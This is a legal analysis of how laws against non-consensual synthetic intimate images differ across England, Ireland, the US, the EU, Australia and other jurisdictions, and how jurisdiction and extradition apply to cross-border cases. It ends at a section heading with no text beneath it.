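# Enforcing the law against synthetic intimate images across borders

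## How one image comes to involve several countries

A synthetic intimate image is a sexual or nude picture or video of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with software without that person's consent. The press usually calls it "deepfake porn". The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user, u/deepfakes, who opened a forum in November 2017 for putting the faces of famous actresses into pornographic videos (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, *The State of Deepfakes*, 2019). Most software at the time required some programming knowledge and a powerful graphics processor. Users need neither the knowledge nor the hardware for nudification tools, which are apps, websites or bots that turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude or sexual one.

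Many countries now punish people who share synthetic intimate images. A smaller but growing number also punish people who make or request them, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly that compares the laws (Bailie, 2026). These laws are hard to apply, partly because the maker, the tool, the website and the person in the picture are often in different countries. Police and regulators have powers in their own country, but they mostly have to ask for cooperation abroad.

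### Real images, synthetic images and images of children

Much of the law on intimate images grew out of a wave of "revenge porn" cases, which Louk (2026) dates to the early 2010s in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*. Typically, someone shared a real picture without the consent of the person in it. The wrong was a breach of privacy, because strangers saw a private moment that a camera had recorded. With a synthetic image, there may never have been a private moment. The source photograph could be a graduation portrait that the victim posted online herself, but she never agreed to the sexual picture made from it.

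This difference changes what a prosecutor has to prove. The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) creates one offence for real images and another for "digital forgeries", its term for synthetic ones. If the image is real and shows an adult, the prosecutor must show that the victim had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone made or obtained it, and that the publisher knew this or should have known. For a forgery, the prosecutor must show instead that the victim did not consent to publication. In both cases, the victim must not have voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, the content must not be a matter of public concern, and the publisher must have intended harm or caused it.

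Congress also limited digital forgeries to images that a reasonable person, viewing the whole, would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". A clumsy collage probably falls outside that definition, although Louk notes that a visibly fake image can still damage a victim's health, reputation and finances. The term "synthetic intimate image" is wider and includes such collages.

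It is less clear whether laws that keep the older privacy wording cover synthetic images. The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, in the text circulated by the Council of the European Union in 2025, obliges its parties to criminalise the non-consensual sharing of intimate images. Article 16 defines such an image as a visual recording "made by any means" which "was private at the time of the recording". The first phrase can be read to include synthetic images, but the second can be read to exclude them, because making a fabricated nude involves no recording of a private scene. A government could plausibly join the treaty, read it narrowly, and leave synthetic images of adults unpunished.

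Images of children are treated separately because the law on them does not depend on privacy or, mostly, on consent. Article 14 of the same convention covers material that "depicts, describes or represents" anyone under 18 in real or simulated sexual activity, although a state may limit the offence to material about existing children or to visual depictions of abuse. Article 14 applies to people who produce, view or possess the material, whereas Article 16 applies only to those who pass on an adult's image. Domestic statutes make the same division. Bailie explains that Northern Ireland prosecutes fabricated images of children under a 1978 order on child protection, which uses the term "pseudo-photograph". In the United States, producing child sexual abuse material carries at least fifteen years in prison, according to Louk, while publishing a digital forgery of an adult carries at most two.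 Governments do not yet agree about images of adults as much as they do about images of children, and the rest of this report deals with adults.

### How common it is

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports the best international survey, which questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries, not including the United Kingdom, in mid-2023. Of these, 8.0% said that since they turned 18, someone had digitally altered their face or body without permission to show them nude or in a sexual way. That question covers any digital alteration, including cut-and-paste edits made without AI. The wording matters a great deal. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people in ten countries were asked about "deepfake pornography", only 2.2% said they had been victims. Neither figure is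 a good guide to 2026, since nudification sites only began to multiply in 2023. By September of that year they had an estimated 24 million users a month, according to an analysis that Louk cites.

*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a more recent survey, in which 3.2% of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without consent. The British figure was 6.1%. These figures are self-reported, so the true rates could be well above or below them. Those who admitted to this conduct most often targeted a current or former sexual partner. The offender may well live in the same town as the victim, in which case other countries become involved through the tool used to make the image and the website used to share it.

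The most quoted statistic in this field, that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, dates from September 2019 and comes from Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. In June and July of that year, they searched for websites devoted to deepfake pornography and counted the videos there, searched the ten most popular mainstream pornography sites, and compared the total with the deepfakes they could find on YouTube and similar services. Of the 14,678 videos they found, 13,254 were on the dedicated sites and 802 on the mainstream pornography sites, which together make up 96%.

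The audit was careful but covered only a small part of the internet. Ajder told IEEE Spectrum, for *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, that the team largely skipped the dark web and did not look much beyond English-language sites. The audit also left out still pictures, which are what nudification tools mostly produce. Even so, its number still appears in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and ASIS International quotes it in a summary of that report.

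Two newer percentages are often quoted with it: 98% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and 99% of the people in the pornographic ones are women. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI* checked these claims after members of the Northern Ireland Assembly used them in January 2026, and traced both to a 2023 report by a cybersecurity firm, Security Hero. A supposed 550% rise since 2019 comes from the same report, and compares its count of 95,820 videos with Deeptrace's 14,678. Part of that rise may be due to differences in how the two reports searched for videos.

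None of these percentages describes victims in general. On the five dedicated sites that Ajder and colleagues examined most closely, every person in the videos was a woman and 99% of them worked in entertainment. In the ten-country survey, 9.4% of men and 6.6% of women reported altered images of themselves. These results are compatible because the websites featured celebrities, while the survey asked ordinary people about anything from a crude joke to a campaign of abuse. Across all the forms of image abuse in the survey, Umbach and colleagues found that women reported more harm.

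Few of these cases reach the police. Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council said in *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025) that 4% of people who contacted the Revenge Porn Helpline had also gone to the police. The statement also mentions work with the Foreign Office to stop borders getting in the way of removing images and pursuing offenders.

### The people and firms behind one image

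The creator makes the image using software that the tool maker runs. The poster publishes it and is often also the creator, but anyone who comes across the image can post it again. The host is the service that stores or displays it, such as a large social network or a small forum. The victim is the person in the image, who may have had no dealings with any of the others.

A tool maker can be hard to identify. DeepNude, an early nudification app whose history Ajder and colleagues set out, went on sale on 23 June 2019 at $50 for a licence. Four days later a journalist wrote about it, the rush of visitors crashed its website, and the makers announced that they would release no more versions. By then other people were repackaging and sharing the program. Two new websites offered what they claimed was an improved version, from $1 a photograph, and on 19 July the original makers put the business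 up for sale at $30,000. It went to an anonymous buyer, and within weeks the program had gone from one identifiable seller to an unknown number.

The tools that followed are even more scattered. Many are built on open-source image models, which anyone can download and retrain. Louk points out that nobody can switch off such a model after its release unless its developer built in a way to do so. The tools' users are also hard to trace because they tend to use throwaway accounts or a VPN, which hides where they are connecting from.

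Behind the host and the tool maker stands a second group of firms, which help a website or app to stay online, earn money and find users:

- A domain registrar sells the website its name and keeps the name pointing to the right place.
- A content delivery network keeps copies of the site on servers around the world so that pages load quickly. It can also hide where the original server is.
- A payment processor moves the money for subscriptions and custom orders.
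- An app store distributes the tool to phones.
- A search engine brings visitors, including people who type in the victim's name.

Websites depend on a domain name, income and visitors, so the firms that supply these matter to anyone trying to stop a site. They usually have fewer legal duties to the victim than the host does. The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, for instance, falls on "covered platforms", which are mainly public services built around user posts, plus sites that publish non-consensual intimate images as a regular business. Congress expressly left out email and broadband providers.

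One organisation can fill several of these roles. MrDeepFakes was both a host and a marketplace where users bought and sold videos. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) reports that in November 2023 the site held about 43,000 videos, which depicted some 3,800 people and had been viewed more than 1.5 billion times. The social network X became both tool and host when users began using Grok, its built-in image generator, to digitally undress people.

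### A woman in Manchester

Suppose someone in Dublin uses a tool run by a Hong Kong company to make a nude image from a photograph of a woman in Manchester. After perhaps ten minutes' work, the creator posts the image on an American social platform. A user whom nobody can identify then copies it to a forum whose operator is hidden. The case now involves the United Kingdom, Ireland, Hong Kong and the United States, as well as wherever the forum is.

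Which of these countries may act depends on jurisdiction, a state's legal authority over people and events. Lawyers divide it into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules about conduct, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to try cases about it, and jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience, for example by arresting someone or seizing a server. Parliament in London can make it a crime to do something in Dublin, and an English court may be entitled to try the case, but English police cannot go to Dublin to make the arrest.

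The classic authority is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the *Lotus*, a French steamer, struck a Turkish vessel on the high seas, killing eight Turkish people. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that Turkey was free to do so, in part because the collision had taken effect aboard a Turkish ship. The court also held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. Turkey could try the officer in practice because he had sailed into its port. Likewise, under Article 5 of the UN convention, nothing in the treaty entitles one party to do in another's territory what that country's law reserves for its own authorities.

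A state makes an extraterritorial claim when it applies its law to people or events outside its borders, and it needs some link to the case to justify that claim. These are the usual links, with the states that might rely on them in the Manchester case, though their statutes may not do so.

| Ground | The link | Who might rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Some part of the conduct took place in the state | Ireland, where the creator was; perhaps also Hong Kong and the United States, for the tool and the platform |
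| Effects | The harm was felt there | The United Kingdom |
| Nationality of the offender | The creator is a citizen | Whichever state issued the creator's passport |
| Nationality of the victim | The victim is a citizen | Whichever state issued hers |
| Residence of the victim | The victim lives there | The United Kingdom |

Territory is the least disputed of these, but it is hard to apply to a digital image. The creator acted in Dublin, a server in a third country may have generated the picture, and the woman's colleagues opened it in Manchester. States commonly claim jurisdiction over offences that begin or are completed on their territory. The effects ground goes further and can apply even when every act took place abroad and only the consequences were felt in the state claiming jurisdiction. Claims based on the victim's nationality have historically met the most resistance, because they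 subject a person to the law of a country that person may never have visited or thought about. Nationality and residence can also differ, so the woman living in Manchester may not be British and the creator living in Dublin may not be Irish.

Several states can hold a good claim at once, and a good claim does not put the creator in a courtroom or take the picture down. The case raises at least these questions:

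- Did the creator commit a crime by making the image, before anyone else saw it, and under which country's law?
- If the United Kingdom wants to prosecute, will Ireland hand the creator over, or would it have to bring its own case?
- How do investigators get the account records that would show who made and posted the image, when an American company holds some of them and a Hong Kong company holds the rest?
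- Must the social platform remove the picture, how quickly, and on whose orders?
- Is it enough to hide the picture from people in the United Kingdom, or must the platform delete it for everyone?
- What can a regulator do about a forum that ignores it and whose operator nobody can name?
- Can any authority outside Hong Kong stop the company from selling the tool?
- Can an American service refuse a foreign order on free speech grounds?
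- If the woman sues, in which country should she do it, and will courts elsewhere honour the judgment?

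## What each country makes a crime: making, requesting, sharing, threatening, possessing

Five acts involving synthetic intimate images are each a crime in at least one country: making an image, asking someone else to make one, sharing it, threatening to share it, and keeping a copy. Nearly all the countries compared here punish sharing, but they differ on the other four acts and on what the prosecutor must prove about the offender's knowledge or purpose (the mental element).

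These differences matter most in cross-border cases, because governments often refuse to help a foreign prosecutor unless the conduct would also be a crime in their own country, a condition known as dual criminality. They also reserve some kinds of help for offences with a long enough maximum sentence.

The table's entries for the Netherlands, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the more serious Irish offence come from Bailie's August 2026 comparison, as do the prison terms for Texas and Florida. The other entries come from the legislation. All the entries concern images of adults, except one for an American offence that protects minors.

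| Where | Conduct | Mental element and consent | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Making | Intentional; no consent and no reasonable belief in it | 6 months |
| England and Wales | Requesting | Intentional; no consent to the request and no reasonable belief in it | 6 months |
| England and Wales | Sharing | Intentional; no consent and no reasonable belief in it | 6 months |
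| England and Wales | Sharing with a harmful or sexual purpose | As above, plus a purpose of sexual gratification; or no consent, plus intent to cause alarm, distress or humiliation | 2 years |
| England and Wales | Threatening to share | Intends to make someone fear the threat, or is reckless about it | 2 years |
| United States (federal) | Publishing a digital forgery of an adult | Knowing; no consent; harm intended or caused | 2 years |
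| United States (federal) | Publishing a digital forgery of a minor | Knowing; intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade, or a sexual purpose | 3 years |
| United States (federal) | Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult | Intentional; to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress | 18 months |
| Texas | Making or distributing | Knowing; no signed written consent | 1 year |
| Texas | Threatening to make or distribute | Intent to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate | 6 months |
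| Florida | Making | Wilful; no consent | 5 years |
| Florida | Soliciting | No consent; knew or should have known that the image was altered | 5 years |
| Florida | Promoting, or possessing in order to promote | Malicious; no consent; knew or should have known that the image was altered | 5 years |
| EU directive (minimum standard) | Making accessible to the public | No consent; serious harm likely | At least 1 year |
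| Ireland | Distributing, publishing or threatening to | No consent; intent to cause harm, or recklessness about it | 7 years |
| Ireland | Distributing or publishing (lesser offence) | No consent; no intent or recklessness needed if the victim suffers harm, distress or a serious intrusion | 12 months |
| Netherlands | Making or possessing | No knowledge or consent on the victim's part | 1 year |
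| Netherlands | Distributing | Knew or should have known that someone made the image deliberately without consent, or knew that publication would be harmful | 2 years |
| South Korea | Making | No consent | 7 years |
| South Korea | Possessing, buying, saving or watching | No consent | 3 years |
| Australia (federal) | Transmitting | No consent | 6 years, or 7 if the offender also made or altered the image |
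| Victoria | Making, distributing or threatening to distribute | No consent | 3 years |
| New South Wales | Making or altering, or threatening to | No consent | 3 years |
| South Australia | Making or distributing | No consent | 2 years |
| South Australia | Threatening to distribute | Intends to arouse fear, or is recklessly indifferent | 1 year |
| Canada | Distributing, or in some circumstances threatening to | No consent | 10 years |

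The English six-month maximums will rise to 51 weeks if ministers ever bring a dormant provision of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 into force.

### Sharing

The English offences of sharing intimate images are in the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* (2003), as amended by the Online Safety Act 2023. Since 31 January 2024 it has been a crime in England and Wales to share an intimate photograph or film of someone who does not consent, unless the sharer reasonably believes that the person does. The photograph or film need only appear to show that person. A "photograph" includes an image "made or altered by computer graphics" that looks like a photograph, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) restates this definition.

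The basic offence does not require any particular motive. The maximum sentence rises from six months to two years if the sharer wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or to give himself or someone else sexual gratification. Jurors who are not convinced of the motive can still convict him of the basic offence.

Ireland's Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences Act 2020 contains two offences. The more serious one requires that the offender meant to cause harm or was reckless about it, which roughly means that he saw the risk and went ahead anyway. The lesser one requires neither intent nor recklessness, only that he distributed or published the image without consent and that this caused the victim alarm, distress or harm or seriously interfered with her peace and privacy. Offenders often describe these images as a joke, according to a survey Hedrih reported. That is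 not a defence to the basic charge in England or the lesser charge in Ireland. For the more serious Irish offence, the prosecutor would have to show that the offender at least saw that someone might get hurt. This should not be hard if he sent a realistic nude of a colleague to her office. It could be harder if he sent it to a friend and believed she would never find out. The maximum sentence is twelve months for the lesser Irish offence and seven years for the more serious one, which is more than three times the highest English maximum.

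Under a single offence in American federal law, a prosecutor must prove that publication either caused psychological, financial or reputational harm or was intended to cause it. Someone who meant no harm can therefore be guilty. But if the victim never learns of the image and loses nothing by it, the prosecutor must prove intent to harm.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also leaves some doubt about how many people have to see the image. It applies to someone who knowingly "publishes" a forgery, but it does not define the word. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal briefing for members of Congress, suggests that a court using the dictionary meaning could decide that an email or direct message to one person is not publication. It also mentions that a federal court took a broader view of publishing in a case about Twitter's direct messages under another section of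 the same statute. If a court found the word ambiguous, it might apply the rule of lenity and give the defendant the benefit of the doubt.

In England, the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* makes clear that giving or showing a picture to one other person counts as "sharing" it. A man who sends a synthetic nude to a single friend has therefore committed an offence in England, but may not have committed a federal offence in the United States.

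Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, sets a minimum standard that European Union members must meet by June 2027. It covers material that someone makes "accessible to the public". The Council of the European Union's text explains that this means potentially reaching a number of people, so one private message probably doesn't count. The conduct must also be likely to cause serious harm, which a court can infer from the circumstances. Article 10 requires each country to set a maximum sentence of at least one year.

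Member states may set stricter rules than the directive requires, but *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, a journal article on the directive, finds that many national criminal codes in Europe do not yet cover sexual deepfakes. Denmark has prepared amendments to its copyright law that would give people more control over their own face and voice, although Bailie reports continuing debate about whether copyright law is the right way to do this.

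The law also varies within the United Kingdom. Scotland already punishes people who disclose intimate photographs, under a 2016 Act, and its government recently consulted on making it an offence to create an intimate image or ask for one. Northern Ireland's Department of Justice has consulted on offences of creating, requesting, sharing and threatening to share sexual deepfakes of adults. In August 2026, the minister was planning to add these offences to a sentencing bill then before the Assembly.

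### Threatening

In England and Wales, a prosecutor can prove the offence of threatening to share an intimate image without proving that the image exists or, if it does, that it is intimate. The offender must have intended the victim, or someone who knows her, to fear that he would carry out the threat, or have been reckless about whether they would fear it. This rule suits synthetic images well, because anyone with a photograph of the victim's face could produce the image in minutes.

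The American statute has no equivalent provision. The offender must threaten to commit the publishing offence, and must do so to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. Congress set a lower maximum sentence for threats about forgeries of adults (18 months) than for threats about real images (two years), although the maximum for publishing is the same for both. In Texas, a threat to make the image is enough, even if the offender does not mention sharing it.

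### Making and requesting

England and Wales have criminalised making synthetic intimate images since 6 February 2026, when a section of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) came into force. The offence applies to a "purported intimate image", which appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state but is not, or not only, a real photograph or film of that person. The creator must have made it intentionally, without the person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. Nobody else has to see the image, and the creator's motive is irrelevant. Editing an existing photograph does not count unless the result shows a person or something intimate that the original did not, so the offence does not cover brightening a real nude.

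A creator who can prove a reasonable excuse has a defence. Parliament did not say what qualifies, but it told ministers to review how the defence works and publish a report within two years.

Requesting is a separate offence, and Parliament wrote it with foreign websites in mind. A person who asks for an image is guilty even if nobody makes it, and wherever the person they asked is located. Agreeing to an offer can count as a request, and so can a post addressed to nobody in particular. A customer in Leeds who orders a custom video from an anonymous seller commits the offence even if the seller takes the money and sends nothing.

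Only a magistrates' court can try either offence, and prosecutors normally have six months from the date of such an offence to bring a charge. Parliament extended this to three years for making and requesting, provided that prosecutors act within six months of having enough evidence. The extra time could be decisive in a case where the account records are abroad. The basic sharing offence still has the ordinary limit. Schedule 13 of the Crime and Policing Act would extend that limit too, but ministers had not set a start date by July 2026.

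Texas takes a similar approach to making. The Texas Legislature created its offence in 2023 for videos made with intent to deceive, then removed both restrictions from September 2025, so the law now also covers still pictures and creators who did not intend to deceive anyone. Its consent rule is the strictest in this comparison. The Texas Penal Code's *Unlawful Production or Distribution of Certain Sexually Explicit Media* (2025) requires the person depicted to have signed a written agreement, in plain language, that includes a general description of the image. Spoken consent, which could be a complete answer to the charge in England, is not enough in Texas. The offence is a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony on a second conviction or if the victim is under 18.

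Florida's maximum sentence for making a synthetic intimate image is five years, ten times England's. Florida Statutes' *Altered sexual depictions; prohibited acts; penalties; applicability* (2026) defines "generate" to include offering or agreeing to make an image, so a seller can be guilty before making anything. It is less clear whether the soliciting offence covers an order for a new image. The offender must have known, or had reason to know, that the image "was" an altered sexual depiction, which better fits a request for an existing one.

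South Korea, the Netherlands and the three Australian states in the table also punish making on its own. The Australian federal offence requires transmission, and having made the image adds only a year to the maximum sentence. The US Congress and the Canadian Parliament have legislated on publishing, distributing and threatening. Bailie lists no Irish offence of making. The EU directive covers production only if someone later makes the material accessible to the public.

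Criminalising the making of synthetic intimate images can simplify prosecution, because police who find one on a suspect's laptop do not have to trace an anonymous post back to him or show that he meant to harm anyone. The image can also do damage before he shares it, for instance if the victim finds it on a shared computer. But the offence covers something that a person does alone and that may never affect anyone else, and police are unlikely to discover most cases. The second objection seems weaker to me, since police also miss most cases of many offences that nobody proposes to repeal.

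### Possessing

Many more people download these images than make them. South Korea has gone furthest in punishing viewers, with up to three years in prison for possessing, buying, saving or watching a sexually explicit deepfake. The Dutch offence also covers possession, with a maximum sentence of one year. In Florida, possession is a crime only if the holder intends to promote the image maliciously.

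The English offences do not cover simple possession of a synthetic intimate image of an adult. Someone in England who saves one from a forum, without having asked for it, commits none of the offences in the table. If the holder also made the image, a court can already take the image and the device containing it by treating them as things used in the crime. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, courts will also be able to order a convicted offender to delete the image and remove any copies he controls from the internet. Disobeying the order will carry up to five years in prison, far more than making the image does. As of August 2026, this part of the Act had no start date.

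Since 29 June 2026, it has also been an offence under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* to make or supply a tool for producing these images.

### What counts as intimate

English law has the widest detailed definition among the statutes quoted here. A person is in an "intimate state" if the picture shows a sexual act, exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, or the use of a toilet. "Exposed" includes body parts visible through wet or transparent clothing, or covered only by underwear. It also includes parts hidden by a hand, an object or digital blurring, if the hidden area is no larger than underwear would typically cover. The law makes an exception for things "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", which would presumably protect an ordinary beach photograph.

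Federal law in the United States is narrower. The TAKE IT DOWN Act borrows its definition from the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, which covers "uncovered" genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, and sexual fluids. The definition also includes sexually explicit conduct, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Texas requires "visible" intimate parts or sexual conduct. Florida includes genitals and buttocks with "less than fully opaque covering", which would include sheer underwear but not ordinary cotton.

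The EU directive may have a serious gap. Its recital on real images refers to sexual activities or "the intimate parts of a person", but for fabricated images it mentions only those in which someone seems to be "engaged in sexual activities". Nudification tools typically produce a picture of a woman standing naked and doing nothing. A country that copied the narrower wording into its own code could fail to cover the most common product of these tools, although a court might close the gap by treating a fabricated nude as an image of the person's intimate parts.

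### How real it has to look

A digital forgery under the TAKE IT DOWN Act has to meet four conditions:

1. It is an "intimate visual depiction", in the sense that Congress borrowed from the earlier statute.
2. It shows an identifiable individual, whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic, such as a birthmark, appears in connection with it.
3. Someone created it with software, AI or other technological means, which includes altering a real picture.
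4. A reasonable person who views it as a whole could not distinguish it from an authentic depiction of that individual.

The fourth condition requires the image to be indistinguishable from a real one when "viewed as a whole". Defendants could argue that an image with a large caption saying it is AI-generated does not meet this test, and Congress did not address the question. Texas, which uses almost the same test, expressly rules out labels and disclaimers as a defence, and so does Florida, where the image must depict a "realistic version" of the person.

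The English test is easier to meet than the American one. The image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film, but it does not have to fool a reasonable viewer. A nude with a slightly wrong shadow or six fingers still appears to be a photograph. In the United States, a defence lawyer would argue that the sixth finger lets a reasonable viewer spot the fake.

In an American prosecution involving an image of an adult, the prosecutor must prove not only that the image meets the definition but also lack of consent, harm and the Act's other conditions. If the image shows a minor, the prosecutor must instead prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Oddly, a publisher who causes harm without any of these intentions can be guilty if the victim is 18 but not, under this offence, if she is 17. The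 gap is probably small in practice, because the Act leaves images that count as child pornography to older laws with heavier sentences.

### Three test images

Suppose three people, none of whom has a real woman's consent, each make an image of her. The first draws an obvious cartoon of her naked and posts it. The second makes a photorealistic nude and keeps it on a laptop. The third alters an ordinary photograph so that she seems to be wearing only opaque underwear, and posts it.

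| Law | Cartoon, posted | Photorealistic nude, never shared | Underwear image, posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | No | Yes | Yes, unless it shows something ordinarily seen in public |
| United States (federal) | No | No | Probably not |
| Texas | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Florida | Probably not | Yes | Only if it leaves part of the buttocks or breasts bare |
| EU directive | Probably not | No | Probably not |
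| Ireland | Possibly | No | Probably |

Most of these laws don't cover the cartoon because nobody would take it for a photograph. Ireland's may, because its 2020 Act defines an intimate image as any visual representation "made by any means", without an express test of realism. Anyone who repeatedly sends such a drawing to the woman may also be guilty of harassment, whatever the law on intimate images.

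Countries differ most on whether it is a crime to make a synthetic nude and keep it private. It is a crime in England, South Korea, the Netherlands, Texas, Florida and the Australian states of Victoria, New South Wales and South Australia. Under the Canadian, Australian and American federal offences, the maker commits no crime until he distributes the image or threatens to.

An image altered to show someone in underwear is the most likely to cause trouble between allies. In England, making and sharing it are both offences, because the alteration adds something the original did not show and underwear counts. The Irish Act also names underwear. An American federal prosecutor would probably have no case, because the picture shows no uncovered body part. The English position is less certain if the garment looks like a bikini, since the defence could say that people ordinarily wear bikinis in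 public.

### Manchester, Dublin and Texas

In the running example, the creator made a nude image of the Manchester woman and then posted it. If the creator had also been in Manchester, making the image would have been a crime even before it was posted, with a maximum sentence of six months. Making it in Texas would also have been a crime, with a maximum sentence of one year, if the image could pass for a real photograph.

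The creator was in Dublin, and Irish law, as Bailie describes it, has no offence of making such an image. If the image had stayed on the creator's computer, the Irish police would have had no intimate-image offence to charge. Because the creator posted it, they face up to seven years in prison if an Irish prosecutor can show intent to cause harm or recklessness. Someone who puts a realistic nude of a named woman on a large social platform will struggle to deny recklessness. Even without that proof, the creator faces up to twelve months for the lesser offence if the posting harmed or distressed the woman.

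Suppose a man in Manchester pays someone in Dublin to make a synthetic intimate image of his former partner without her consent and keep it private. He would be guilty under English law of requesting the image, but the person who made it would have committed no intimate-image offence in Ireland.

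## Prosecuting a creator or poster who is abroad

Suppose the English police have identified the creator of the Manchester image, who is still in Dublin. To get a conviction in England, prosecutors need a court with jurisdiction over what the creator did, and they need to bring the creator before it.

### Where the offence happens

IICSA's *Children Outside the United Kingdom Phase 2 Investigation Report*, from a public inquiry into child sexual abuse, explains that courts in England and Wales generally try only offences committed there. When the offence involves an online post, it is hard to say where it was committed. English courts used to look for the place of the last act, or of the "gist" of the crime. In a 2004 fraud case, *R v Smith (Wallace Duncan) (No 4)*, the Court of Appeal stopped looking for a single location and held that England has jurisdiction if a "substantial measure"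 of the activities making up the crime took place there.

The same court applied this test to a website in *R v Sheppard and Whittle*, which the lawyer Julia Hörnle describes in SCL's *The Internet and Criminal Jurisdiction* (2010). Stephen Whittle wrote racist articles in England and emailed them to Simon Sheppard, who edited them and uploaded them to a server in Torrance, California. Both sides accepted that the material was lawful in California, according to SCL's *Internet Publication* (2010), and the two men argued that they had published it only there. The court disagreed, because they had written, edited and uploaded the material in England and expected people in England to read it. Their site mentioned the cost of posting printed copies to English addresses. The court called the server "merely a stage in the transmission of the material", and prosecutors did not have to show how many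 people in England had viewed the material.

In two earlier obscenity cases, the Court of Appeal took a broad view of where publication happens. In 2000 it held that images on a foreign website are published again when someone downloads them in the United Kingdom, according to *R v Graham Lester Ian Waddon* (2000), a case note by the LCCSA, a solicitors' association. In *Regina v Perrin* (2002), it held that a prosecutor did not have to show where the major steps in publication took place, and that one police officer seeing the material was enough for publication.

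But the defendants in all these cases were based in England, whereas this creator is in Dublin. Hörnle considers someone who writes and edits unlawful material abroad and then makes it available in England. A literal count puts two links abroad and one in England, so an English court would have no jurisdiction. Hörnle suggests that whether the defendant aimed the material at England may be more relevant. If so, the creator would be much more exposed to prosecution in England after sending the link to the woman's colleagues than after posting it somewhere that nobody in Manchester was likely to look.

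Making the image, which began and ended in Dublin, is a separate offence. The source photograph may have come from Manchester, but it is hard to see how a substantial measure of the making took place in England.

Article 12 of the EU's Directive 2024/1385 requires each member country to claim jurisdiction if any part of the offence took place on its territory or if the offender is its national. For online offences, jurisdiction must extend to those committed using technology accessed from the country's territory, wherever the service provider is based. A country may also choose to cover offences against its own nationals or residents.

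American courts presume that Congress legislates only for American territory unless a statute clearly shows otherwise. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes a person who uses an online service "in interstate or foreign commerce" to publish a forgery, but the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) that a general reference to foreign commerce does not overcome the presumption. An American prosecutor with a suspect abroad would probably do better to argue that the publishing happened in the United States, for instance because the suspect used an American platform.

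The offence of transmitting intimate material in Australia's federal Criminal Code covers acts done partly in Australia, acts abroad that have a result in Australia, and acts by Australian citizens anywhere. A foreigner who acted wholly in another country has a defence if that country has no equivalent offence, and prosecutors need the Attorney-General's consent to bring the case.

### English offences committed wholly abroad

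Section 72 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* lets courts in England and Wales try certain sexual offences committed in other countries. A schedule to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will add five intimate-image offences to the list, but ministers had not brought it into force by July 2026. Two of the five concern taking or recording real pictures. The other three can involve synthetic images: sharing them with intent to cause alarm, distress or humiliation; sharing them for sexual gratification; and threatening to share them. The schedule does not add the offences of basic sharing, making or requesting.

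Section 72 began as a measure against child abuse by British people overseas. The new entries go into a paragraph of the list that has no age limit of its own, so they appear to cover images of adults as well.

The rule depends on who the offender is. Suppose the creator posts the image from Dublin in order to humiliate the woman:

| The poster | Must the act also be a crime in Ireland? | Could England try it under section 72? |
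|---|---|---|
| A British national, wherever resident | No | Yes |
| An Irish citizen living in the UK who posts while visiting Dublin | Yes | Yes |
| An Irish citizen living in Dublin who later moves to the UK | Yes | Yes, after the move |
| An Irish citizen who stays in Dublin | – | No |

Where the act must also be a crime abroad, the court assumes in the prosecutor's favour that it is, unless the defendant serves a notice disputing this and giving reasons. In the Crown Court, the judge decides the point without the jury.

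Even after the change, section 72 will not cover an Irish citizen who never leaves Dublin. English prosecutors would then have to argue that enough of the sharing took place in England. The requesting offence does not help them either, because it covers requests made to people anywhere in the world but does not extend to a customer who sends the request from abroad.

### How extradition works

If an English court does have jurisdiction, prosecutors can ask another country to arrest the suspect and hand them over. Details vary between treaties, but a request usually goes through these stages:

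1. Prosecutors choose the charge and check that its maximum sentence is long enough, commonly at least twelve months.
2. They send the request. Between the United Kingdom and the United States it goes through diplomatic channels. Between the United Kingdom and EU countries, as within the EU, it takes the form of an arrest warrant that passes between judicial authorities.
3. Police in the other country arrest the suspect, and a court there considers whether the conduct would be a crime under its own law. The names of the two offences need not match.
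4. The court considers any grounds for refusal. For example, the suspect may already have stood trial for the same acts, or the offence may have taken place on the court's own territory.
5. A judge approves or refuses the surrender. In cases between the United Kingdom and the United States, a minister makes the final order.
6. The country that receives the suspect can normally try them only for the offences covered by the surrender.

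The last stage normally prevents English prosecutors from having someone extradited on a sharing charge and then trying them for a making offence that was too minor for extradition.

### Why a six-month offence fails

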